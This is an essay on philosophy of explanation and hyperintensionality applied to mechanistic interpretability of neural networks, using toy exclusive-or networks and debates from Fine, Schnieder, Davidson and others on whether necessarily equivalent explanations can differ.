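# Can mechanistic descriptions replace explanations in human concepts? Hyperintensionality and neural network interpretability

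## When two explanations count as the same

In logic and the philosophy of language, a sentence is called hyperintensional if replacing one part with another that holds in exactly the same possible circumstances can turn the sentence from true to false. Many philosophers think that sentences with "because" are hyperintensional. If they are right, two explanations can rest on facts that hold in exactly the same possible circumstances and still differ as explanations. Philosophers disagree about whether such a difference comes from the world, the words people use to describe it, or the psychology of the people who want the explanation.

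Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, try to explain how a trained neural network behaves by examining its internal parts. Neural networks are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher can use familiar concepts and say that a model answered "Paris" because it recognised a question about France. Or she can list the numbers inside the network and the arithmetic that led from the question to the answer. If both explanations are correct, could the second replace the first and still answer every why-question that the first answered? That depends on when two explanations count as the same, and philosophers have a test that bears on this.

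### The substitution test

The test uses a sentence with a gap. We fill the gap with one statement, replace it with another that matches it in some respect, and check whether the whole sentence can change from true to false. Sentences differ in how closely the two statements must match to rule out such a change.

Philosophers call a gap in a sentence *extensional* when only the truth or falsity of what fills it affects whether the whole sentence is true. The gap in "It is not the case that ___" is an example. If Ann owns no boat, then "It is not the case that Ann owns a boat" is true, and it stays true if we replace "Ann owns a boat" with any other false sentence, such as "Paris is in Spain".

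The gap in "It could have been the case that ___" needs a closer match between statements. "Ann owns a boat" and "Ann is taller than herself" are both false, but Ann could have owned a boat and could not have been taller than herself. The gap is *intensional*, which means that one statement can safely replace another if the two are necessarily equivalent, or true at exactly the same possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. "A boat belongs to Ann" is necessarily equivalent to "Ann owns a boat", so either can fill the gap without changing whether the whole sentence is true.

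Suppose Ann has applied for a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) describes an applicant's prospects in two ways, as a 40% chance of succeeding or a 60% chance of failing. These descriptions are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Yet psychologists who study framing have found that people more readily believe in a good outcome when they hear about the chance of success. So "Ann believes that she has a 40% chance of succeeding" could be true while "Ann believes that she has a 60% chance of failing" is false. A place in a sentence is *hyperintensional* if swapping necessarily equivalent expressions there can change whether the sentence is true. The logician Max Cresswell introduced the word in 1975 for places where swapping logically equivalent expressions can have this effect. Philosophers now use it more broadly, to include expressions that are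 equivalent because of mathematics or the nature of things.

Beliefs are an easy case, since people can fail to notice that two claims are equivalent. "Because" is harder. The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white, but it sounds wrong to say that snow is white because the proposition that snow is white is true. The two claims joined by "because" are necessarily equivalent, so "because" is hyperintensional by the substitution test. This conclusion relies on intuitions about what sounds right, and some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, distrust such intuitions.

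If the verdict is reliable, it shows that necessary equivalence is not enough to make two explanations the same, but it doesn't settle what would be enough. They might have to be synonymous, or they might only have to pick out the same structure in the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on how fine the distinctions should be.

### Act, text and content

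Some apparent disagreements about explanation arise because people use the word for different things. *Preliminaries* (2023), the opening chapter of a philosophical book on explanation, follows the philosopher Benjamin Schnieder in separating three uses. An explanation can be an act, such as a teacher explaining something to a class. It can be the text or speech that carries out the act, typically a sentence with "because" in it. Or it can be the content of that text or speech, the answer to a why-question, which stays the same when someone translates the text into French.

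An act of explaining can fail even when the content of the explanation is faultless. The chapter describes a bad teacher who gives students sentences to memorise. One correctly states that the heavenly bodies move as they do because of their masses and locations, and another states the law of gravitation. The students cannot follow the mathematics, and the teacher does nothing to help. He has told them the full reason the planets move as they do, but he has not explained it to them.

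Whether a mechanistic description can replace an explanation in human concepts is a question about the content of an explanation, not the act of explaining. The most common complaint against a list of a billion numbers, that nobody can follow it, is about the act. It applies equally to the teacher's handout, which leaves nothing out. Someone who thinks the numbers omit part of the answer has to name a why-question that they don't answer, however patient and clever the reader.

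Philosophers divide the content of an explanation into the *explanandum*, which is the thing to be explained, and the *explanans*, which explains it. *Preliminaries* follows the metaphysician Jonathan Schaffer in dividing the explanans further, into sources and links. When a rock breaks a window, the rock's impact is the source, and the laws of nature are the link from the impact to the broken glass. Two explanations could therefore have the same sources but different links. In a neural network, the sources would be numbers at one stage of the computation, and the link would be the rule for computing the next stage's numbers from them.

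### What a network is, and three ways to describe it

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. It works in stages called layers, each of which applies a function to the result of the one before. The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes this as f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where n is the network's depth. A typical layer contains many small units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the results, usually adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A popular choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. Activations change with the input, while the weights and biases stay fixed after training. From here on, "weights" refers to both weights and biases.

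Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, the training examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what any earlier layer should do, which is why the earlier layers are called "hidden". Anyone who wants to know what those layers do therefore has to investigate the trained network.

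*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise defines a language model as a function from strings of symbols to lists of numbers, with one number for each symbol in the alphabet. The paper adds that this is a sufficient description of the function, but that interpretability requires understanding the process that computes it.

Researchers often sort descriptions of that process using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who illustrated it with a cash register. At the *computational* level, the register adds. Addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers expect, such as that the order in which goods are rung up should not affect the total. The *algorithmic* level covers how numbers are written and added, perhaps as decimal digits with carrying, though other procedures would give the same totals. The *implementation* level covers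 what physically carries out the procedure, and gears, transistors or a child with a pencil could all carry out the same one.

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to chatbots. The computational level covers what training rewards, which is mostly predicting the next word or piece of a word. This is enough to predict and explain some of a chatbot's behavior without describing the network's insides. For example, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text.

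The border between algorithm and implementation is less clear, and a mechanistic description can fall on either side depending on whose definition is used. Ku and colleagues put the study of artificial neurons and circuits (the subsets of components that produce a given behaviour) at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve that level for the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them. They count a step-by-step account whose stages match the network's layers as algorithmic.

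Whether two explanations agree can depend on the level of abstraction at which they are compared. Several groups trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2, and reached conflicting conclusions about what the networks had learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels. According to its analysis, the circuits differ from one network to another, but a single more abstract algorithm describes them all. So we can't say whether two of these networks work the same way without specifying the level.

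### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Two toy networks, invented for this report, illustrate the difficulty and are small enough to check by hand. Each takes two numbers, x and y, and returns one number.

- Network F computes ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1).
- Network G computes ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

F is the worked example in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, and G is added for contrast. Both have one hidden layer with two units. The table gives each unit's activation and the output.

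| Input (x, y) | F: ReLU(x + y) | F: ReLU(x + y − 1) | **F output** | G: ReLU(x − y) | G: ReLU(y − x) | **G output** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | **0** | 2 | 0 | **2** |

Networks F and G both compute exclusive-or on the four binary inputs, giving 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. But at (2, 0), F gives 0 and G gives 2.

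For two binary inputs, "exactly one input is on" and "the inputs differ" are necessarily equivalent, where "on" means equal to 1. Yet the first seems like the right explanation of why F returns 1 on (1, 0), and the second seems like the right explanation of why G does. If the two explanations are swapped, each sounds slightly off.

The hidden activations support this impression. F's hidden layer has the same pair of activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and different pairs for (0, 0) and (1, 1), as we would expect if F counts how many inputs are on, regardless of which, and subtracts a penalty when the count reaches two. G's hidden activations are identical for (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the inputs are equal, and distinct for (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the inputs differ in opposite directions. In Marr's terms, F and G have the same goal but different algorithms, as long as the inputs are binary.

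Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account behaviourally faithful to a network when it yields the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations. As an account of F, G's recipe would meet the behavioural standard on the binary inputs but fail the explanatory one.

F and G have a precedent in philosophy. In 1982 Elliott Sober imagined a machine with two detectors in a row, which Marshall (2022) examines at length in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*. The first detector passes on a piece of wire only if it is a closed figure with straight sides, and the second lets it out only if it has three angles. A wire triangle comes out. Sober held that it came out because it was a closed straight-sided figure with three *angles*, and not because it was one with three *sides*, though no possible closed straight-sided figure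 has three of one without three of the other. If that is right, necessarily equivalent facts can differ in what they cause. The second detector responds to angles rather than sides, since on its own it would let through an open zigzag of four straight pieces, which has three angles.

Marshall thinks the argument fails. He replies that the angle detector responds to whether the wire has three angles, whether or not the figure is closed, and the zigzag shows that having three angles is not necessarily equivalent to having three sides. He also considers a popular principle on which one fact causes another if the second would not have held without the first. On that principle, the fact about sides and the fact about angles either both cause the output or neither does. Anyone who credits the angles alone has to assume from the start that facts can differ even if they hold in exactly the same possible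 worlds, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

The same reply works, up to a point, against F and G. A doubter can say that the description that really fits F is "the inputs sum to one", and the one that fits G is "the inputs are unequal". Those descriptions are not necessarily equivalent. They differ at (2, 0). They also differ at (½, ½), where F returns 1 and G returns 0. On this view, the contrast between the networks is an ordinary one between descriptions that happen to agree on four inputs. I think this fairly explains why the two phrases sound different.

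That is a reasonable explanation of why the two phrases sound different, but it does not solve the problem, because of the kind of thing a network is.

### Why the truths about a fixed network are necessary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as mathematical objects, deterministic functions whose weights can be inspected exactly. If we take this description at face value, the statement that F returns 0 on (1, 1) is a statement of arithmetic, because "F" names a particular formula and its output on that input is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. On the standard view, arithmetic holds at every possible world, so the statement does too. Likewise, that the unit ReLU(x + y − 1) has the value 1 on (1, 1) is as necessary as 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The same reasoning applies to a network with a hundred billion weights, although the calculation is longer.

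It follows that any two true statements about what a fixed network computes on a given input are necessarily equivalent, since both are true at every world. Now put them after "because":

- F returns 0 on (1, 1) because the unit ReLU(x + y − 1) has the value 1 there and its output weight is −2.
- F returns 0 on (1, 1) because both inputs are on.
- F returns 0 on (1, 1) because seven is a prime number.

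The last explanation is absurd, while the other two, one mechanistic and one in a human concept, are candidates for a good explanation. If we identify a statement with the possible worlds where it is true, all three have the same explanans, the statement true in every possible world. With this approach, we can rule out an explanation that contains a falsehood, such as a wrong activation, but we cannot distinguish a relevant truth from an irrelevant one, let alone one correct explanation from another.

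Most sciences avoid this problem because their explanations have contingent sources. A rock that broke a window, for example, might have missed it. The theory that the rock broke the window and the theory that frost broke it are true in different possible worlds, so an investigator can treat them as different without taking a view on hyperintensionality. But what a fixed network does on a fixed input could not have been otherwise. Marshall's solution was to look for a nearby pair of statements that are not equivalent. No such pair exists here, because "1 and 0 sum to one" and "1 and 0 are unequal" are both true in all possible worlds.

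The doubter can still compare general descriptions instead of statements, and do so across possible *inputs* instead of possible worlds. "Sums to one" and "are unequal" apply to different pairs of numbers, so this comparison distinguishes them. Much practical interpretability work takes a similar approach. But networks can differ internally without differing in output on any input. If we multiply the weights leading into G's hidden units by ten and divide the weights leading out by ten, every nonzero hidden activation grows tenfold, but the output stays the same on every input. Few people would say that the altered network needs a new explanation. A standard that requires only the same outputs ignores the steps in between, while one that requires every internal number to match treats a change of scale as a change of explanation. A useful standard has to fall somewhere between these two.

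"What if" questions cannot be taken for granted either. Suppose we ask what F would return on (1, 1) if its unit ReLU(x + y − 1) had the value 0. Read strictly, this question is about something impossible, because the unit's value on (1, 1) is 1. Philosophers dispute whether such conditionals, called counterpossibles, have informative answers. Researchers routinely ask these questions by overwriting activations in the network.

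Truths about networks can be necessary without being obvious. Fermat's Last Theorem is a necessary truth, but mathematicians still learned something from its proof. Similarly, a researcher who finds out what a hidden unit does has learned something, even if that fact could not have been otherwise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science because it studies formal objects the way a naturalist would, by observing, conjecturing and experimenting.

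The argument covers only a network picked out by its weights, and people usually pick networks out in other ways. "The model on the company's server" refers to whatever weights the company loaded, and it could have loaded others. Other facts are contingent too, including which questions users type, whether the chips work properly, and which words many chatbots draw at random from the network's output. An explanation of why a user saw "Paris" on her screen on Tuesday will contain such facts, and possible worlds can distinguish it from rivals that get them wrong.

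A network's history is also contingent. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that exclusive-or has other solutions equivalent to F, that the solution training reaches depends on the initial weights, and that in practice training would seldom produce such clean whole numbers. A training run that ended near F might have ended near G if it had started from different weights. Someone who asks why a laboratory's network counts its inputs instead of comparing them may want to hear about the initial weights and the training examples, both of which could have been different.

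## The case that explanatory differences lie in the world

The fact that seven is prime does not explain why a network returns 0 on some input, even if both facts hold in every possible world. One possible account is that explanation depends on features of the world that necessary equivalence is too coarse to capture. On that view, someone who cites seven's primality as the explanation is mistaken about the world, just like someone who blames frost for a window that a rock broke.

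Daniel Nolan defended this idea, now known as worldly hyperintensionality, in a 2014 paper on metaphysics. Lenta (2023), in *Sources of hyperintensionality*, explains how Nolan sorts phenomena by the language we need to describe them. Running might count as extensional, if we can describe it by mentioning only the actual arrangement of legs and bodies. Necessity counts as intensional and belief as hyperintensional. Beliefs are representations, but Nolan thinks we also need hyperintensional language for matters that have nothing to do with representation. He takes this as good evidence that some hyperintensional differences come from the world.

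An obvious objection to this argument is that a theory is itself a piece of language, so a feature of the theory might come from the language and not from what the theory is about. Lenta responds with a comparison to necessity. "The number of my fingers is necessarily even" is false if it means that Lenta had to have an even number of fingers, but true if it means that ten, the actual number, had to be even. Most philosophers now accept that this second kind of necessity belongs to the number and not to our description of it, even though we need the word "necessarily" to report it. The comparison suggests that worldly hyperintensionality is coherent, but examples are needed to show that it exists.

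### Socrates and the set that contains only him

The best-known example comes from Fine's *Essence and Modality* (1992). A thing's essence is what it is to be that thing. Many philosophers had assumed that a property is essential to a thing if the thing must have that property whenever it exists. Fine argues that this definition counts far too many properties as essential.

On standard views about sets, the set whose only member is Socrates must exist whenever he does, and he must belong to it whenever both exist. So Socrates must belong to the set if he exists. If every property a thing must have is part of what it is, then belonging to this set is part of what Socrates is. Fine finds this implausible, because understanding what a person is doesn't require knowing which sets the person belongs to. The reverse claim, that having Socrates as its member is part of what the set is, seems right.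 Necessity cannot distinguish the two claims, because Socrates must belong to the set whenever he exists, and the set must contain him whenever it exists.

Other necessary truths cause similar trouble. There must be infinitely many prime numbers whether or not Socrates exists, so there must be infinitely many if he does, but this is no part of what he is. Worse, truths about the essences of other things are also necessary, so the assumption would make them part of everything's nature, and anyone who discovered the nature of one thing would have discovered the nature of everything. We could require an essential property to be relevant to the thing that has it, but Fine replies that we would then need to explain why Socrates is relevant to the set while the set is not relevant to Socrates. The only answer Fine can see appeals to their natures, which the requirement was supposed to explain.

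Robertson Ishii (2024), in *Two Senses of ‘Essence’ and a Straw Man*, objects that Fine's opponents never held the view he attacks. She distinguishes what a thing is from how it must be, and argues that the tradition following Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* did not use the second to explain the first. Even if she is right, her distinction allows for two notions of essence, and the case for worldly differences requires only that the two differ.

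The example also applies to explanation. The set exists because Socrates exists, but he doesn't exist because the set does. Metaphysicians call this kind of non-causal dependence *grounding*. Lenta challenges those who attribute hyperintensionality to the limits of human minds to say which limit is responsible here. Someone can fail to realise that two names belong to one man, but a person who has mastered set theory and knows all about Socrates still sees a difference between him and the set. This is a good reply to anyone who attributes the difference to ignorance, but a weaker one to a conceptualist, who attributes it to how competent people conceive of sets and their members.

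The substitution test can mislead in such cases. *Is grounding a hyperintensional phenomenon?* argues that grounding is hyperintensional in the traditional sense only if we express it with a connective, such as "because", that joins two sentences. If we say instead that one fact grounds another, we can replace "the fact that Socrates exists" with any other name for the same fact, and the claim stays true. A defender of worldly differences can accept this, because her main point is that there are two facts here, even though they hold in the same possible worlds.

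### The direction of "because"

Schnieder's *A Logic for 'Because'* (2011) gives an argument that relies on fewer assumptions about essence. The set {2} contains a prime number because it contains 2 and 2 is prime. It is a necessary truth that {2} contains a prime number, so if we could swap necessarily equivalent statements after "explains why", the fact that 2 is prime would also explain why Fermat's Last Theorem and every other necessary truth hold. To avoid this result, we need only accept that some necessary truths have explanations and that they don't all have the same one.

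Schnieder then develops a logic for "because", starting from the idea that a sentence built with "and", "or" or "not" is true or false because of the simpler sentences inside it. If it is raining, then it is raining or snowing *because* it is raining. Likewise, "it is not the case that it is not raining" is true because it is raining, and not the other way round. In symbols, from p we may infer "¬¬p because p". A further rule makes "because" asymmetric, so if p because q, then it is never true that q because p. Since p and ¬¬p are logically equivalent, they are true in the same possible worlds, so no difference between worlds could account for the direction of the explanation.

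Philosophers have relied on this asymmetry since Plato. Schnieder (2010), in *A Puzzle About 'Because'*, discusses the dialogue in which Euthyphro defines being pious as being loved by the gods. Socrates gets him to admit that the gods love pious things because they are pious. But on Euthyphro's definition, pious things would be pious because the gods love them, and the two facts cannot explain each other. Schnieder argues that an account of what makes something pious must do more than give necessary and sufficient conditions, since these are symmetric.

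Schnieder's logic covers non-causal explanations, and he leaves open whether it covers others. It excludes uses of "because" that give evidence, as in "The Shermans are at home, because their lights are on". He mentions that James Woodward doubts whether explanation is always asymmetric. He also notes that emphasis can matter. Suppose a hungry Adam chose an apple over a pear because he dislikes pears. "Adam *ate* the apple because he was hungry" seems true, but "Adam ate the *apple* because he was hungry" seems false. Something besides the structure of the world appears to affect which of these sentences we accept.

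The rules also don't show where the asymmetry comes from. To prove them consistent, Schnieder gives "because" an artificial meaning on which "p because q" is true when p and q are both true and p contains more symbols than q. Every rule holds under this interpretation, though he doesn't suggest that it captures the English word. So as far as the rules alone show, the asymmetry could reflect only sentence length. They support a claim about the world only together with cases like Socrates and his set, where neither side of the explanation is just a longer way of writing the other.

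In *Hyperintensionality: For or Against?* (2026), Fine debates Timothy Williamson, who suspects that judgements about explanatory differences project features of language onto the world. To check that a difference doesn't come from our choice of words, Fine recommends picking out the things in question first and only then asking whether one explains the other. A difference that came only from having two names for one thing should then disappear. But if we call the proposition that it is raining P, it still seems that P is true because it is raining, and it still seems wrong to say that it is raining because P is true.

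### Reasoning about what could not happen

Some of the examples that Nolan and others use come from science, and many of them involve counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" clause is impossible. On the standard theory of conditionals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true if kangaroos topple over in the possible worlds most like ours where they have no tails. When the "if" clause is impossible, there are no such worlds, so nothing could make the conditional false, and the theory counts every counterpossible as true.

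That seems wrong in some cases. No regular solid can have more than 20 faces, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a steel one with 36. It seems true that it would have more faces than a steel dodecahedron, which has 12, and false that it would have fewer. These claims are apparently about steel, not about how we represent it. The encyclopedia also describes a model in which the number of prey killed depends on the number of predators. No forest could contain 7 + 1/π foxes, but the model gives a definite result for that number and a very different one for 105 + 1/π.

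Such conditionals are harder to dismiss as philosophers' puzzles if scientists need them. Whether scientists need them also matters for the "what if" questions researchers ask when they overwrite a network's activations. Jenny (2018), one of several philosophers who think counterpossibles have a role in science, uses the example of relative computability, the study of which problems we could solve if we had a solution to some other problem. Standard results in the field are enough to show how such an argument might go.

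The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. No program can do this for every program and input. Suppose one could, and call it H. We could then write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. Run on its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H can't exist.

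Mathematicians can still ask what H would let us do. For example, they can ask whether we could use it to decide if a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true however we interpret its non-logical words. A sentence is valid exactly when it has a proof. We can write a program that goes through all the proofs one by one and stops if it finds a proof of our sentence, and we could use H to find out whether the program stops. So it is true that if H existed, we could decide validity.

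The second conditional, that if H existed we could decide every statement of arithmetic, looks false. H would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because we could write a program to search for an exception and use H to find out whether the search ever stops. But it's less clear how H could settle whether there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13), because finding another pair never proves that there are infinitely many. If the second conditional is false, we have one true counterpossible and one false one with the same "if" clause, and the standard theory is wrong.

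But the contrast is weaker than it looks, because the second conditional is true when taken literally. Let T be a procedure that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each number, T uses H to check whether a search for twin primes above it would ever succeed, and T stops if the result is no. So T stops if and only if there are finitely many twin primes. If H is a program, then T is a program too, and we can use H to determine whether T stops. With similar procedures, we could settle every statement of arithmetic.

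To make it false, we have to treat H as an outside source of answers, called an oracle. It answers questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that consult it. Such an oracle is possible because the list of correct answers exists as a mathematical object, even though no program could produce it. A sceptic can therefore say that the science needs only ordinary theorems about oracles, and that the counterpossible is a loose way of stating them. She can treat the steel example similarly, since 36 is greater than 12 whether or not any regular solid has 36 faces.

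According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLoone and colleagues (2023) found that trained biologists converge in their judgements about a class of counterpossibles. This agreement suggests that the biologists are doing more than guessing, but it is evidence about how they reason, and people with the same training can share a mistaken rule of thumb. The encyclopedia lists Dohrn (2024) as a sceptic about the role of counterpossibles in science.

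### Four ways to make finer distinctions

Philosophers who accept these differences need a theory of content that allows for them, and the encyclopedia surveys several. We can apply these theories to the two explanations from the exclusive-or example, "exactly one input is on" and "the inputs differ". The inputs x and y are each 1 (on) or 0 (off).

The theory of exact *truthmakers*, developed mainly by Fine, starts from the states of affairs that make a sentence true. An exact truthmaker contains nothing irrelevant to the sentence's truth. Franz's napping is an exact truthmaker for "Franz is napping", but the larger state in which Franz naps and Daniel plays backgammon is not. Combining a truthmaker for A with one for B gives a truthmaker for "A and B". A truthmaker for either A or B is a truthmaker for "A or B", and whatever makes A false makes "not A" true.

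These rules can separate necessarily equivalent sentences. In the debate with Williamson, Fine compares "Johnny is having ice cream" with "Johnny is having ice cream, or he is having ice cream and chocolate". They are true in exactly the same circumstances, but the second has an extra truthmaker, the state in which Johnny has both. Fine adds that we can draw this distinction even if facts that necessarily hold together are the same fact. A sentence can relate to several facts, and two necessarily equivalent sentences can relate to different ones. So hyperintensional language could describe a world that is not hyperintensional. Nolan's argument from the language we need to the nature of the world has to rule this out.

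The two explanations can go through the same rules:

- "Exactly one input is on" says that x is on and y is off, or y is on and x is off. It has two truthmakers, one for each case.
- "The inputs differ" denies that x is on if and only if y is on. The denial is true either because x is on without y, or because y is on without x. Those are the same two truthmakers.

The states that make the sentences false also match, so the theory gives the sentences the same content. This result depends on how we translate the English into logic. If we translate the first phrase as "at least one input is on, and not both", the rules combine each way for at least one input to be on with each way for one to be off. This gives the same two truthmakers plus two impossible ones, such as x's being both on and off. Fine's theory allows impossible states, so it gives this version a different content from the other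 two. A related theory by Stephen Yablo builds its truthmakers out of possible worlds, which excludes the impossible states and gives all three versions the same content.

On the simpler translation, both phrases are true of the input (1, 0) because of the same fact, that x is on and y is off. If one phrase still explains a network's output better than the other, the difference must lie in the link between input and output, which for networks F and G is the computation between them.

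Williamson objects that truthmakers work for a few simple kinds of sentence but are hard to extend to others. For example, it's difficult to say what makes it true that there are no dragons, except that there are no dragons. This problem is less pressing for a network with two inputs, where being off is just having the value 0.

The theory of *structured propositions* easily distinguishes the two explanations. It says that a proposition is built from what the parts of a sentence stand for, so "Robin loves Batman" expresses a structure containing Robin, the relation of loving, and Batman, in that order. "The inputs differ" expresses a structure containing the relation of differing, while "exactly one input is on" expresses a structure containing the property of being on and the idea of exactly one. Because these structures have different parts, they are different propositions.

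The theory can draw too many distinctions. "It's windy and rainy" and "It's rainy and windy" seem to say the same thing, and they would explain a cancelled picnic equally well. But their structures have the same parts in a different order, and order distinguishes "Robin loves Batman" from "Batman loves Robin". Defenders can add a rule that ignores the order of parts joined by "and", but they would need an independent way to decide which differences matter. So a difference in structure alone doesn't show that the two weather sentences explain different things.

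A third approach adds a *subject matter* to the circumstances in which a sentence is true. We can think of a subject matter as a question that groups together the cases with the same answer. "How many inputs are on?" groups (0, 1) with (1, 0) and leaves (0, 0) and (1, 1) each on their own. "Which input is larger, if either?" groups (0, 0) with (1, 1) and separates the other two. Network F's hidden layer groups the inputs in the first way, and network G's groups them in the second. This seems to fit the intuition that the phrases explain different things. But on Yablo's account, a sentence's subject matter depends on its truthmakers and falsemakers, and our two phrases have the same ones. To distinguish the phrases by subject matter, we have to decide which question each one answers.

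The last option is to add *impossible worlds*, including some where exactly one input is on and yet the inputs do not differ. With enough of these worlds, we can distinguish any two sentences, even "A and B" from "B and A". This makes the theory useful for describing what confused people believe. But the theory needs restrictions if it is to guide explanation, because otherwise every change of wording would count as a change of explanation.

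### Why no single scale fits "knows" and "because"

Hyperintensional expressions don't form a single scale from least to most sensitive. On such a scale, a more sensitive expression would block every substitution that a less sensitive one blocks, and others too. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample, inspired by Hornischer (2017), that uses Lois Lane, who knows Clark Kent but doesn't know that he is Superman.

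| Pair of statements | After "Lois Lane knows that …" | Before "… because Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum" |
|---|---|---|
| Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum / "Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum" is true | Swapping them makes no difference | The first gives a falsehood, the second a truth |
| Clark Kent is in New York / Superman is in New York | The first gives a truth, the second a falsehood | Swapping them makes no difference |

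In the first row, Lois knows how truth works, so if she knows one of the statements, she also knows the other. But while Clark's love of the museum can explain why a sentence reporting it is true, it cannot explain itself. In the second row, Lois knows that Clark is in New York but doesn't know that Superman is. Yet if his love of the museum explains why Clark is there, it also explains why Superman is there, since they are the same man. Each expression allows a substitution that the other blocks, so neither is finer than the other.

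This gives some support to the worldly view. If the truth of a "because" sentence depended only on what people know or believe, we would expect that replacing "Clark Kent" with "Superman" could change it. Lenta makes a similar point about the singer Marilyn Manson, whose real name is Brian Hugh Warner. Manson is an artist because he is a singer, and this also explains why Warner is an artist, whatever his fans believe about Warner. Lenta concludes that tying explanation to how we represent things risks making too many distinctions. The argument assumes that swapping two names for the same thing never changes whether a "because" sentence is true, but Williamson's examples involving synonyms cast doubt on this.

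The logician Hannes Leitgeb has doubted that any single theory will cover all hyperintensional expressions, and the Lois Lane case gives a reason to agree with him. The case also limits what we can infer from surprise or ignorance. If a researcher knows the value of a unit in a network and then discovers that both inputs are on, her discovery shows that the two statements differ for the purposes of "knows", but not that they differ as explanations of the network's output.

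## The case that explanatory differences come from description and psychology

People who judge that two explanations differ may be responding to the wording rather than to what the explanations are about. Philosophers of science debated this possibility before Cresswell coined the word "hyperintensional", asking whether causal explanations are extensional. If they are, a true causal explanation stays true when we replace any expression in it with another that stands for the same thing.

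### Causes and causal explanations

Donald Davidson gave an example in which a hurricane causes a catastrophe. Tuesday's *Times* reports the hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe on page 13. It is then true that the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*, but this wouldn't help anyone who wanted to know why the catastrophe happened. Davidson distinguished causal relations, which hold between two events however we describe them, from causal explanations, which have to describe the events in a way that shows why one led to the other.

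In his 1967 paper "Causal Relations", Davidson also gave a formal argument against treating "caused" as a word that joins sentences. A simplified version uses "because":

1. The window broke because a rock hit it.
2. The window broke because the number that is 1 if a rock hit it, and 0 if not, is equal to 1.
3. The window broke because the number that is 1 if Paris is in France, and 0 if not, is equal to 1.
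4. The window broke because Paris is in France.

The steps from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 each replace a statement with a necessarily equivalent one. The step from 2 to 3 replaces one description of the number 1 with another. If "because" allowed both kinds of replacement, any truth would explain why the window broke. Someone who thinks "because" is hyperintensional will reject the step from 1 to 2. But we could instead reject the step from 2 to 3, since the two descriptions pick out the same number only contingently. So the argument is a problem for the view that "because" is an extensional connective between sentences, but it doesn't show that "because" is hyperintensional.

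Anscombe (1969), in *Causality and Extensionality*, discusses a formal argument that "because" is not an extensional connective. If it were, the truth of "p because q" would depend only on whether p and q are true. Reversing the clauses of a true sentence would then never make it false, but it clearly can. She concludes that "because", like "before" and "after", only appears to connect propositions, and that this form is "borrowed clothes" that hide the real structure.

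Levin (1976) argued in *The Extensionality of Causation and Causal-Explanatory Contexts* that causal explanations are extensional too. In his view, people had confused two kinds of sentence, "c caused e" and "c caused e because c is D". The second kind explains, and it refers to the feature D as well as the event c. This could account for the hurricane example. "The event on page 5 caused the catastrophe because it had violent winds" is a good explanation, although it identifies the hurricane by its place in a newspaper. "The hurricane caused the catastrophe because it was on page 5" is a bad one. But being on page 5 and having violent winds are different features, so exchanging them doesn't test extensionality, which requires two expressions for the same thing.

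Stern (1978), in *On the Alleged Extensionality of "Causal Explanatory Contexts"*, replied that Levin had not shown that ordinary "because" sentences are shorthand for his longer form. She also objected that his argument runs into problems of scope. Suppose Ann mentioned the hurricane's violent winds, and consider "The hurricane caused the catastrophe because it had the feature Ann mentioned." On one reading, the sentence picks out a feature, the winds, and claims that this feature explains the damage, which is true. On the other, it claims that Ann's mentioning the feature had something to do with the damage, which is false. Replacing "violent winds" with "the feature Ann mentioned" is safe only on the first reading, where Ann's description identifies the feature but is not part of the explanation. The safe replacement is therefore little evidence about expressions inside the explanation.

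Stern proposed treating explaining as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like promising or warning. Whether the act succeeds can depend on which of several expressions for the same thing the speaker chooses. This would account for the newspaper example without appealing to any special facts about page numbers. The speaker named the right events, but in words that could not give her listener what he wanted.

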